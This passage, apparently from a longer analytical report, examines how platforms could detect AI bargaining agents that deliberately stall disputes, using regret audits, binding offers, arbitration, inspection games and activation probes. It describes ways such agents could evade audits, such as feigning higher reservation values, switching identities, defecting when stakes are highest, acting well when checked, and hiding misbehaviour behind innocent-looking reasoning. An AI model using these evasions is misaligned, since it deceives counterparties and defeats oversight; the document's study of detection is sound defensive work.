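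The firms had apparently not stopped colluding. Prices usually fall when a cartel breaks up, but these didn't fall significantly. Instead, losing firms more often bid above the secret maximum price, so they couldn't win. The 2023 draft also compares how much work narrow winners and narrow losers had recently won, which should be equal if the firms are competing. The difference remained after the letters.

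This is the clearest real case in the literature of parties learning how a detector works and changing the conduct it measures while apparently keeping the same aim. It involved people rather than AI agents, and the letters carried no penalty. An AI agent given the same explanation could probably adjust faster. The firms still looked suspicious, though, because their new conduct was also a well-known sign of collusion. Kawai and Nakabayashi argue that the cartels had to either lower the winning bid or have the losers bid above the maximum, so a second test could catch those that didn't give up profit.

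### Measuring regret

Tests like these look for particular patterns. A regret audit instead estimates how much more a seller could have earned by responding better to the market. A colluding seller typically has high regret, because it could earn more today by undercutting its partners.

The result depends on what the auditor compares the seller's prices with. "Best-in-hindsight" regret compares them with the best single price for the whole period. Calibrated regret is stricter. For each price that the seller used, the auditor looks only at the rounds in which it used that price, and finds the price that would have earned the most in those rounds. If pₜ is the price in round t, and uₜ(p) is what a price p would have earned then, calibrated regret over T rounds is roughly

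max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

where σ is any rule that replaces each price with another one or leaves it unchanged.

In an invented example, a hotel has as many busy days as quiet ones. It charges $120 on busy days and $80 on quiet ones. The table gives its daily profit at three prices.

| | $120 | $100 | $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy day | $960 | $1,000 | $800 |
| Quiet day | $240 | $400 | $560 |

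The hotel earns an average of $760 a day. The best single price, $100, would have earned only $700, so the hotel has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it overcharges on every busy day, as a hotel cartel would want. Charging $100 whenever it charged $120 would have earned it $40 more on half of all days, so its calibrated regret is $20 a day.

The hotel hides its overcharging behind useful information about demand. Hartline and colleagues prove that a check of best-in-hindsight regret can also miss high prices when neither seller has such information. In their example, one seller uses a common type of learning algorithm that favours whatever price would have earned the most so far. The other seller can get the first to charge more than a competitive price in a large share of the rounds. Both then earn more than they would under competition, and neither has any best-in-hindsight regret in the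 long run. If both had low calibrated regret, their prices would have to be close to competitive.

The stricter measure would matter in bargaining too. A company with hundreds of disputes might settle most of them quickly and stall only when its storage is valuable. Its overall results could be better than any fixed policy's. An auditor would have to look separately at the disputes in which the company refused a particular kind of offer.

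### Passing with a higher cost

An auditor usually doesn't know a seller's costs, so Hartline and colleagues calculate regret for every cost in a plausible range. The seller passes if the lowest result is below a threshold. The researchers acknowledge in their 2024 paper that a seller can still charge too much and pass by acting as though its costs were higher than they are, or by ignoring information that would have led it to lower its prices.

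The 2025 paper shows the first of these in a simulation. Two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 used a simple learning algorithm to set prices between 0.05 and 0.95 over a million rounds. They usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55.

When its rival charges 0.65, the first seller earns 0.169 a round by charging 0.60 and would earn about 0.176 by charging 0.50. But if its cost were 0.25, 0.60 would be its best price. The audit estimated the seller's regret at about 0.012 for its true cost and about 0.003 for a cost of 0.3. With a regret threshold of 0.006, the seller fails the audit if the auditor knows its cost and passes if the auditor considers 0.3 plausible.

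The algorithm had the correct cost, and nobody had told it to pretend otherwise, but it arrived at prices that suited a higher cost. An auditor searching its instructions for a false cost would have found nothing. Hartline and colleagues recommend investigating which costs are reasonable in the market, and suggest that the law could require outside vendors' algorithms to log the costs that sellers enter.

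### Offers that fit no reservation value

These economists developed their methods for auctions and posted prices, so applying them to bargaining is an analogy. A party's reservation value takes the place of a seller's cost. The auditor also has to calculate regret as if delay were worth nothing to the party, because a party that is deliberately prolonging the conflict may have no regret when judged by its real interests. The audit can expose such a party only by judging its conduct against the interests of an honest one.

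Suppose a buyer has offered a seller $62,000 and the offer remains open. The seller rejects it and then proposes $58,000. No reservation value explains this, because a seller that can accept $58,000 would be better off with $62,000, and one that can't shouldn't have proposed $58,000. A change in the seller's circumstances doesn't explain it either, because $62,000 is still better than $58,000.

The test is reliable only if the two offers are alike in everything but price. An honest seller might prefer 58 today to 62 in a year, or to 62 from a buyer who may not pay. The first offer must also still be open when the seller proposes the second. If a seller rejects 62 hoping for 70 and the buyer then withdraws the offer, the seller may reasonably propose 58.

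A competent prolonger would rarely fail this test, because if it asked for 58, the buyer would accept at once and end the dispute. The prolonger would do better to ask for 62, refuse when the buyer agrees, and ask for 62 again a month later. But an honest hard bargainer could do the same. It might take the buyer's quick agreement as a sign that the buyer would pay more, then return to 62 after learning otherwise. This may be bad faith under some rules, but a reservation value below 62 can explain it.

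Steady refusal is even easier to explain as honest bargaining. A seller that refuses everything below 80 acts exactly like an honest seller whose reservation value is 80. It fails the audit only if outside evidence shows that its real value is no higher than, say, 65. Even then, the auditor has to allow that the seller may have been holding out for a better offer.

A firm that gives up profit in today's auction for the sake of later ones doesn't count as competitive, but honest bargainers routinely turn down acceptable offers because they hope for better ones. An audit of refused offers is therefore most informative when the offers are final and the party has nothing better to wait for. The auditor also knows what would have happened if the party had accepted, whereas it can only guess how the other side would have answered a different proposal.

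Suppose a seller's agent handles 100 similar disputes. Each ends with a final offer of 60, 65, 70, 75 or 80, and each amount occurs 20 times. The agent accepts only the offers of 80. The table shows how much more it would have gained on average per dispute by accepting every offer above its supposed reservation value.

| Supposed reservation value | Average regret per dispute |
|---|---|
| 60 | 6 |
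| 65 | 3 |
| 70 | 1 |
| 75 or 80 | 0 |

If the auditor tolerates an average regret of up to 2, the agent passes as long as a value of 70 is plausible, but fails if there is evidence that the value is at most 65.

A prolonger that expects this can adapt by also accepting ten of the 20 offers of 75, which would reduce its regret at a value of 65 to exactly 2 and let it pass. It would still refuse 70 of the 100 offers, while an honest seller with a value of 65 would have reason to refuse only the 20 offers of 60. Better evidence about the seller's position therefore helps little if the auditor tolerates too much regret. But if the auditor tolerates none, a single mistake would get an honest agent flagged.

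In the warehouse dispute, the party prolonging the conflict is the one that pays, so it has to pretend that the most it would pay is lower than it really is. A retailer that refuses to pay more than $58,000 passes the audit unless the auditor has evidence that it would really pay more to avoid arbitration. The audit can't overcome the statistical limit on detection, but it helps the investigator identify which fact to look for.

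### Short records and changing minds

A safe test needs a lot of data, and few bargaining parties produce much. The 2025 paper by Hartline and colleagues gives a formula for the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable audit. With ten possible prices, all used equally often, and a threshold of 5 percent of the highest price, 95 percent confidence requires about 80 million rounds. This is a worst-case figure, and their simulation used only a million. But a dispute may have 16 rounds, so even a company with hundreds of disputes would have far fewer than a million. Hartline and colleagues consider the method more suitable for online markets with very frequent sales.

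The rule about 62 and 58 doesn't need a long record because it depends on logic rather than averages, but it assumes that the agent keeps track of open offers. An AI agent that forgets the offer of 62 would break the rule without trying to prolong the conflict, so a platform might ask the agent to confirm its proposal before flagging it.

Regret audits also count poor bargaining as misconduct. Hartline and colleagues accept that a seller with a bad algorithm could fail the audit without colluding, but argue that good algorithms are easy to obtain. That argument is less convincing for bargaining, because language models tend to aim for a fixed point however strong their position is. An honest company could therefore have high regret because it bought an ordinary agent.

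Honest parties may also change their reservation values as they learn during a dispute. A seller may refuse a final offer of 62 from one buyer because it expects a second buyer to pay 70, then accept 58 six weeks later because the second buyer has disappeared. No fixed reservation value fits both decisions. The 2024 audit assumes that a seller's cost stays the same, and a bargaining audit with the same assumption would flag this seller.

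The test for missing bids avoids the problem, since a firm that could raise all its bids without losing auctions should do so even if its costs change every time. The rule about 62 and 58 also avoids it, but detects very little. If an auditor allows the reservation value to change freely, a prolonger can explain almost any other refusal by saying its position was different that week. A reasonable compromise would be to allow a change only when the party can name an event that caused it, such as the loss of another buyer, and the investigator can verify that event.

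## Evidence that remains hard to fake

An audit of offers can't show what terms a party could have accepted, so an investigator also needs evidence that an agent can't produce just by choosing its words and numbers carefully.

### Binding acts

Suppose the warehouse keeps open a binding offer of $65,000 that the retailer's agent can accept at any time. Accepting ends the dispute, and the goods have to leave the warehouse. Acceptance is a costly signal because it leaves a retailer that is prolonging the dispute $25,000 worse off than stalling for ten weeks would, but costs little to a retailer that only hoped for a slightly better price.

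Accepting a deal is evidence against deliberate prolongation only if the acceptance is final. Reid and colleagues recommend giving owners time to cancel large commitments that their agents make, which is sensible protection against an agent's mistakes. But a party that wants to prolong the conflict could accept a deal, cancel on the last day allowed and reopen the talks.

Refusing a binding offer is much weaker evidence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration* (Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening, 2024), 204 students bargained in pairs over a claim. The claimant knew whether the claim was strong or weak, while the payer knew only that a third of claims were strong. If a pair failed to settle, a computer arbitrated and each student lost 75 cents. Claimants with weak claims refused about a quarter of the offers that should in theory have suited both sides,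 although they could expect no more from arbitration. Nobody in the experiment could gain from delay, so a detector that treated such refusals as evidence of deliberate prolongation would have flagged honest people.

A party can also post a deposit and lose part of it for every week without a settlement. If the retailer loses $5,000 a week, delay costs it more than the $4,000 a week it saves on storage. If it loses only $3,000, it still gains $1,000 a week, so it could post the deposit to look sincere and keep stalling. The operator has to set the loss above the retailer's gain from delay, which it may not know. It also has to keep the forfeited money from going to the other side, or the warehouse would profit from delay.

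Experiments by Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992) suggest that people settle more often when disputes are more expensive. In the working-paper version, *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, dispute rates were much lower when there was no arbitrator and a failure to agree destroyed the whole sum. But a deposit would put the same pressure on honest parties. A retailer that needed three weeks to check the warehouse's charges would lose $15,000, and one that was short of cash might be unable to post a deposit.

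Agreeing to a deadline may be cheaper for an honest party than for one that is prolonging the dispute. If both sides agree that an arbitrator will decide in two weeks unless they settle first, the prolonging retailer would save only $8,000 on storage. Going to arbitration would cost it a net $72,000, so it would rather sign at $65,000.

### Final-offer arbitration

An arbitrator can award any amount in conventional arbitration but must choose one side's offer in final-offer arbitration, which makes an extreme offer risky.

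Suppose the arbitrator's preferred award is equally likely to be anywhere between $60,000 and $80,000, and the arbitrator chooses whichever offer is closer to it. The warehouse submits an offer of $75,000.

| Retailer's final offer | Chance that the arbitrator chooses it | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| $65,000 | 50% | $70,000 |
| $60,000 | 37.5% | $69,375 |
| $55,000 | 25% | $70,000 |
| $50,000 | 12.5% | $71,875 |
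| $45,000 | 0% | $75,000 |

An agent that padded its opening demand is likely to lose if it repeats that demand in final-offer arbitration. But a prolonger would file the same $60,000 as an honest retailer, because by then it has already benefited from cheap storage and only wants to pay as little as possible. Final offers are therefore better evidence of what a party thinks the case is worth than of whether it was stalling. If agreeing to this procedure disadvantages a prolonger at all, it is mostly because the hearing has a fixed date.

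In 1996, New Jersey changed its default procedure for police and fire officers' pay disputes from final-offer to conventional arbitration. Kong, Silveira and Tang, in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, estimate that the information in the parties' offers was more than twice as precise under final-offer arbitration as under conventional arbitration, where the gap between offers more than doubled. Conventional awards still came closer to the ideal wage under state law, because the arbitrator didn't have to choose between two imperfect offers.

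Several American states adopted final-offer arbitration for public employees, which can be seen as a way to encourage settlements. Most experiments don't support the theory, described in IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution*, that a less predictable outcome makes people more willing to settle. Farber and colleagues found at least as many disputes under final-offer arbitration as under comparable conventional arbitration, and later experiments reviewed by Dorobiala and colleagues found dispute rates 5 to 12 percentage points higher. In all these experiments, both sides had the same information and negotiated before they filed their final offers.

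Dorobiala and colleagues changed both conditions. Their claimants knew more than the payers, and some pairs filed their offers first and negotiated afterwards.

| Procedure | Disputes predicted by theory | Disputes observed |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional arbitration | 33% | 41% |
| Final-offer, talks before filing | 33% | 56% |
| Final-offer, talks after filing | 25% | 37% |

The difference between 41 and 37 percent could easily be chance, but 56 percent is clearly higher than either. Pecorino, Solomon and Van Boening (2025), in *Dispute Resolution in the Signaling Model*, also found the highest dispute rate when talks came before filing, 10 percentage points higher than under conventional arbitration. In that experiment the better-informed side made the demand.

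According to the trade site ADR Times, 89 percent of cases settle before final-offer arbitration, compared with 75 percent before conventional arbitration. This comparison is weak evidence unless the disputes were otherwise similar. The experiments suggest that a platform should have the parties file their offers first and then leave them time to talk. The American Arbitration Association's default rules do this by having the parties exchange offers two weeks before the hearing.

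An honest party can have good reasons to refuse final-offer arbitration, including a dislike of risk. Kong and colleagues find that the New Jersey unions disliked risk, so they filed moderate offers and won more often, but the uncertainty still left them worse off going into arbitration than a party that didn't mind risk.

A party may also refuse arbitration because it doesn't know what others pay. Dorobiala and colleagues quote a court filing from AT&T's merger with Time Warner, according to which video distributors were reluctant to use arbitration because they would have to make final offers without knowing what similar companies paid. In the researchers' model, the less-informed side expects to pay $2.17 a round under conventional arbitration and $2.70 under final-offer arbitration when talks come first. A retailer that doesn't know the going rate for storage would have the same reason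 to refuse arbitration.

Willingness to arbitrate can also be poor evidence of good faith. Under the No Surprises Act, a 2020 US law that protects patients from unexpected medical bills, a provider outside an insurer's network can take a payment dispute to final-offer arbitration. Officials expected about 17,000 disputes a year. Hoadley, Watts and colleagues report in *The No Surprises Act IDR Process* that parties had filed 4.8 million by the end of 2025. CMS, the federal agency that runs the system, reports in its *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* that providers won about 85 percent of decisions in the second half of that year. A party with those odds gives up nothing by agreeing to arbitrate, whether or not it wants a settlement.

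### Who gains while the dispute lasts

The investigator can ask what delay was worth to the retailer instead of what its agent did. The old storage contract shows what the retailer pays now, and any storage company can quote a price for short-term space. If the quote is $4,000 a week higher, the retailer has a motive to stall.

Nothing the agent says can remove this motive. The retailer could remove it by renting other space, but then it would no longer gain from delay. The retailer could also hide the motive, for example by having a sister company hold the lease, so the investigator needs to look beyond the company named in the dispute. The agent's vendor may have a motive too. If it charges for each week of negotiation, it gains from a long dispute even when its client doesn't.

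Motives are most useful for deciding which parties to check. The detector in the earlier example, with its threshold at 50, caught 42 of 50 prolongers but flagged about 150 of 950 honest parties. If only 200 of the 1,000 parties gain from delay, including all 50 prolongers, the operator can apply the detector to just those 200. It would still catch 42 prolongers but flag only about 24 honest parties.

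Those 24 have done nothing wrong, but they happen to need something that delay provides. The improvement also depends on the operator knowing about every motive. A retailer waiting for a competitor to fail, for example, would have a motive that appears in no contract. If prolongers learn to keep their scores low, checking motives will still protect most honest parties, but the detector will catch few prolongers.

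A motive can also be so common that it barely helps tell parties apart. According to The Daily Beast's *Republican Senators Clash in Wild Public Scene*, the Faster Labor Contracts Act, a bill before the US Congress, states that companies opposed to unions use delay to "sap labor organization resolve". That may well be true of many employers, but it doesn't show which ones are stalling.

The medical billing disputes show that strong incentives can fall well short of proving misconduct. HaloMD, a company that specialises in arbitrating for providers, filed 22 percent of all disputes in the second quarter of 2025, and its median award that quarter was more than eight times the official benchmark. Hoadley and colleagues also report that administrative and arbitrators' fees came to $844 million in six months, and they suggest that arbitrators' incentives may be one reason ineligible disputes persist.

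Insurers accuse HaloMD and some providers of deliberately flooding the system with ineligible claims. Anthem alleges that 55 percent of HaloMD's submissions against it were ineligible. But as of March 2026, Hoadley and colleagues knew of no decision in any of the insurers' lawsuits. In July, Healthcare Dive (2026) reported that federal judges had dismissed several cases against HaloMD because they thought the courts had no authority to intervene. A spokesperson for the federal agency told the Wall Street Journal that "the system is being gamed", but that doesn't establish what any one company intended.

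The numbers also have an innocent explanation. If insurers' first payments are too low, we would expect providers to challenge them often and usually win. Providers argue that the official benchmark is wrong, so even an award of eight times the benchmark isn't conclusive. These companies are accused of starting too many disputes, not of prolonging them, but someone investigating prolongation would find it just as hard to infer intent from motive.

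### Records held by others

In an invented version of the warehouse dispute, the retailer's agent writes to the warehouse in early March that the retailer hopes to settle within days. On the same day, the agent tells a storage company that the retailer won't need space until mid-May.

Suppose a retailer's agent tells a warehouse that the retailer wants to settle their dispute by March, but tells a storage company that it won't need space until later. The message to the storage company is better evidence of what the retailer expects, because if it were false and the dispute ended in March, the retailer would have nowhere to put its goods. It risks nothing comparable by misleading the warehouse. A storage booking with a cancellation fee would be even better evidence. Anything the agent tells another counterpart just to get a lower price is much weaker evidence, since bargainers bluff in those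 negotiations too.

Even the message about mid-May doesn't prove prolongation. An honest retailer might want to settle in March but doubt that the warehouse would agree, and book its space accordingly. The investigator would want to know whether the retailer had also asked for a provisional booking in March, as one with real hopes of a deal probably would.

Outside records can also provide evidence that an audit of offers lacks. If the retailer's accountants have set aside $72,000 for the dispute, its claim that it can't pay more than $58,000 is hard to believe, though the retailer may be bluffing to get a better price rather than to prolong the dispute.

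The investigator should get such records directly from whoever holds them, because a party may hand over only some of them or alter them. The platform's rules could require parties to consent to this when they join. Reid and colleagues also recommend shared logs that nobody can secretly change, in which each organisation cryptographically signs the record of its own agents' actions. As they point out, a signature proves only that the organisation committed itself to the record, not that the action happened. An agent can sign a false statement, but its owner can't later deny having made it.

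Billing disputes suggest that comparing an offer with other deals is practical when there are enough deals. CMS reports that providers often base their offers on what the same insurer paid them before, or on rates they have agreed with that insurer or others in the same state. An arbitrator can compare an offer with those rates. But the official benchmark, meant to represent an insurer's median contracted rate, is the subject of a long court fight over how to calculate it, and providers have accused insurers of not fully disclosing information about it. A prolonger can't easily fake a record that the opposing party holds, but that party may have its own reasons to shape it.

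Confidentiality limits all of this evidence. The storage company may have promised not to reveal its customers' plans, and the retailer may not want the warehouse to see its accounts. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods for certifying a claim without revealing the underlying information. An agent could show that it has enough money without disclosing its balance, and the retailer could prove that it had booked space from 10 March without revealing the price. These methods keep the details of a true claim private, but they don't make a party disclose an awkward fact. An honest company may also refuse to certify something for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

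### Many disputes together

Prolonging that is hard to detect in one dispute could be very clear across thousands. In the earlier example, combining ten disputes raised the chance of catching a moderate prolonger from 26 to 94 percent. Some markets already have the data for this. CMS recorded 1.37 million new billing disputes in the second half of 2025, and the ten largest filers accounted for about 66 percent of them. CMS also publishes the offers and outcomes of individual decisions.

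A prolonger can avoid this by changing its identity. If it registers under a new one after every two disputes, the operator can combine only two disputes at a time, and the chance of catching it falls to 41 percent. Being flagged then does it little harm, because it was going to abandon the identity anyway. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend tying each agent to an owner whose identity any counterpart can verify. Without verified owners, a platform could charge for new identities, but honest newcomers would also have to pay.

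An agent can also keep its identity, build up trust, and defect when the stakes are highest, which Reid and colleagues call "last-mile betrayal". Suppose a company concedes the honest rate of 3 points a round in nine small disputes but only 1 point a round in a large one. Its average over all ten is 2.8, so the pooled test would catch it only 35 percent of the time, while a test of the large dispute alone would catch it 99 percent of the time.

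The operator can do better by combining data from several disputes with evidence about incentives. Suppose a company has ten disputes in which it gains from delay and ten in which it doesn't, each with 16 rounds. The operator compares the company's average concession in the two groups, using a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of companies whose behaviour doesn't depend on the gain. A company that concedes an average of 3 points when it doesn't gain from delay and 2.5 when it does is flagged 72 percent of the time.

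A company's disputes where delay is profitable can be compared with everyone else's disputes, or with its own disputes where delay costs it money. The first comparison has a 94 percent chance of flagging a prolonger. The second has a lower chance but is much fairer to tough bargainers, since an honest company that always concedes 2 points a round has only a 5 percent chance of being flagged. A prolonger that wants to pass as such a company has to concede just as slowly when delay costs it money, which makes the imitation expensive.

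But the two groups of disputes must be alike in other ways. If the disputes in which a company gains from storage also involve more valuable goods, the value of the goods might explain why it concedes more slowly. Few companies will have twenty comparable disputes, and if a company always gains from delay, there is no second group to compare.

It may also be unclear whether the same AI agent took part in all the disputes, because providers update models under unchanged names, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

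Kaplan addresses a similar problem by first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. The samples should not differ on average, so any gap between them indicates how much apparent change is only noise. A platform could ask each company to record its agent's exact version and settings, then run this comparison before treating a change in conduct as suspicious. But companies that rent a model may not know its exact version.

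Pooling also requires gathering records of confidential disputes in one place. A competitor with access to the pool could estimate a company's reservation values from its past offers. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation can't control what happens to its data once another organisation has it. The pool's operator could collect only scores, but then nobody could check whether the disputes behind them were comparable.

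### Checks that nobody can predict

An operator doesn't have the resources to investigate every dispute thoroughly, but it can keep parties from knowing which ones it will investigate. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

Suppose prolonging a dispute leaves a retailer $25,000 better off than signing. A full check, including outside storage records, catches 80 percent of prolongers, and each one caught pays $100,000. If the operator checks a share q of disputes at random, prolonging pays only if

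$25,000 > q × 0.8 × $100,000

Checking a little more than 31.25 percent of disputes therefore removes the incentive.

The operator has to keep checking even after every party has stopped prolonging disputes, which is hard to sustain. If each check costs $2,000 and finds nothing, somebody will want to cut the budget. Suppose instead that the operator checks only when it expects the benefit to cover the cost, that a check catches a prolonger 80 percent of the time, and that each catch is worth $20,000 to the operator. A check then breaks even when one in eight parties is prolonging, since 0.125 × 0.8 × $20,000 is $2,000. In equilibrium, one in eight parties prolongs and the operator checks 31.25 percent of disputes.

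Doubling the penalty would then halve the number of checks but leave the number of agents prolonging disputes the same. Harsher penalties save the operator money, but they reduce prolongation only if the operator commits to a fixed rate of checking. The operator can publish that rate without weakening the deterrent, as long as it keeps secret which disputes it will check.

Evidence is also harder to fake when agents can't predict when the operator will check. If the operator always checked disputes in their fourth week, agents could stall for three weeks and then cooperate. Reid and colleagues similarly advise hiding the conditions that trigger automatic limits on shared resources, so that agents can't game them.

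An agent that can tell it is being checked may behave well until the check ends. The operator can avoid this by choosing disputes at random after they have ended and requesting records that already exist. By then, the agent can't change what it told the storage company in March. The penalty also has to be collectable. A small retailer that can pay only $20,000 would still gain from prolonging a dispute, even if the operator checked every one.

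### Inside the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before answering. An agent ordinarily can't choose its activations the way it can choose polite words, so they may reveal something its messages don't.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that a model distinguishes tests from real use. They built a probe for each layer of a model from 16 pairs of prompts, each with one version addressed to a real user and one to an evaluator. The average difference between the activations for the two versions gave a direction, and the probe measured how far a new prompt's activations pointed that way. They then tested the probes on real conversations and on questions from an honesty benchmark.

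In all six openly available models, the probe on the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, but probes on some other layers did worse than guessing. Assuming normally distributed readings, a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 that wrongly flagged 5 percent of real conversations as tests would identify only about 18 percent of tests. The tests and conversations also differed in topic and style, but the probe was built from closely matched pairs, which makes those differences less likely to explain the result.

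The models' activations often didn't match what they wrote. At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses to the benchmark contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the probe's readings barely predicted which responses contained one. Heidari and colleagues also steered four of the models by adding the probe's direction to their activations as they wrote. Steering towards the test side made three of them more likely to mention being tested, while the fourth gave irregular results and sometimes no answer.

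Steering, which means adjusting a model's activations, could help a tester whose simulated disputes look artificial. In an experiment Kaplan describes, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used steering to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. A tester could steer the retailer's agent in the same way and see whether it settles without steering but stalls when steered to act as if the dispute were real.

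That would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't establish a motive for stalling. Steering might make an honest agent bargain harder by changing something else. Honest agents also recognise tests, so recognising one doesn't show an intent to delay. Nobody seems to have published a probe for prolongation, which would need many examples of stalling where the motive was known. The motive may also be in the retailer's instructions rather than in the model.

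Kaplan's own experiment shows why examining a model's activations can still be worthwhile. Kaplan trained two small models on medical advice, varying how much of it was harmful, and compared their activations with their answers. In a model that reasons before answering, the activations shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, but the answers hardly changed until that share reached 90 percent. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers also shifted steadily. An agent's conduct under one setting can therefore hide a tendency that appears under another. But the experiment used deliberately harmful training on two small models and did not involve bargaining. The model's written reasoning also showed no sign that it was hiding bad intentions.

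The other side in a dispute will rarely be able to use any of these methods. As Kaplan notes, neither outside evaluators of closed models nor people who use a model through a provider's interface can see its activations. The warehouse can't see them, and neither can the retailer if it rents its model. The model's developer could run the test, or give access to an auditor that both sides trust, but it may not want to help investigate its own customer.

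Training an agent to pass a known probe might make its activations misleading too. Kaplan cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model penalised for suspicious written reasoning learned to misbehave while writing reasoning that looked innocent. It would therefore be safer for auditors to keep their probes out of developers' training.

### Removing the gain from delay

A platform can also make stalling unprofitable, without having to determine why a party is stalling. In the warehouse dispute, it could require the retailer to pay the market price for storage while the talks continue, an extra $4,000 a week. Ten weeks of delay followed by arbitration would then cost a retailer that was deliberately prolonging the dispute the full $80,000, so it would rather sign at $65,000.

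The extra payment shouldn't all go to the warehouse. If its space would otherwise be empty, the $4,000 is nearly all profit, and the warehouse becomes the one that gains from prolonging the dispute. The platform could let the warehouse recover its real costs and hold the rest, but somebody would have to establish those costs.

In parts of Canada, an arbitrator can impose a first contract when an employer and a new union fail to agree. Slinn and Hurd (2011), in *First Contract Arbitration and the Employee Free Choice Act*, distinguish four models of these laws. The "fault" model typically requires evidence of bad-faith bargaining, according to the labour site RankandFile.ca, so someone must still answer the question that divided the panels in the hospital case. Slinn and Hurd prefer Quebec's "no-fault" model and a British Columbian one built around mediation, which use arbitration to support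 bargaining rather than to remedy misconduct.

Johnson (2010), in *First Contract Arbitration*, compared Canadian jurisdictions that introduced such laws at different times and found that the laws at least halved the incidence of strikes and lockouts over first contracts. Weinberg (2015), in *A Quantitative Assessment of the Effect of First Contract Arbitration*, found 20 to 37 percent fewer decertifications, in which workers formally remove their union, in provinces with these laws. Parties seldom ask for arbitration and arbitrators seldom impose a contract, so Johnson suggests that the possibility of arbitration alone encourages bargaining. But neither study measured how often employers stalled, and Johnson found no significant effect on how long strikes and lockouts lasted.

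Compulsory arbitration can replace the old gain from prolonging a dispute with a new one, as the American billing disputes suggest. Virginia has its own arbitration system for some of these bills. Hoadley and colleagues report that it handled 252 cases in a year when parties took more than 34,000 Virginia cases to the federal system. Providers won 45 percent of the state cases, compared with 85 percent of federal cases nationally in 2024. The systems cover different claims, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the idea that people use arbitration less when it pays less. If an arbitrator regularly gave the retailer a better price than the warehouse would, the retailer would stall until the deadline and let the arbitrator decide.

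The Faster Labor Contracts Act would bring a form of first-contract arbitration to the United States. National Law Review's *On the Clock?* (2026) sets out the timetable. Bargaining must start within 10 days of the union's request. After 90 days without agreement, either side can call in a federal mediator, and if 30 days of mediation fail, a panel of three arbitrators sets a binding two-year contract. The House passed the bill in June 2026, but according to National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026), a Senate committee still hadn't voted on it six months later.

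Under this timetable an employer could delay a contract by only about four months, however well it imitated a hard bargainer. It would hurt parties with good reasons to take longer. American employers and new unions take an average of 465 days to reach a first contract, according to NHPR's *House approves bill to speed up union contract negotiations* (2026). Some of that is surely stalling, but Gregory Hoff, a lawyer for an association of personnel executives, told NHPR that contracts can run to hundreds of pages and are important to get right the first time. Hoff also doubted that an outside arbitrator would understand a workplace better than the people in it.

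A retailer that needs three weeks to inspect damaged goods, and has nowhere else to put them, would pay an extra $12,000 for storage. It would also bargain from a weaker position, because the warehouse would know that each week was costing the retailer money. The platform could exempt parties with a good reason to wait, but parties prolonging the conflict on purpose would claim the exemption too, so an investigator would again have to decide whose reasons were real.
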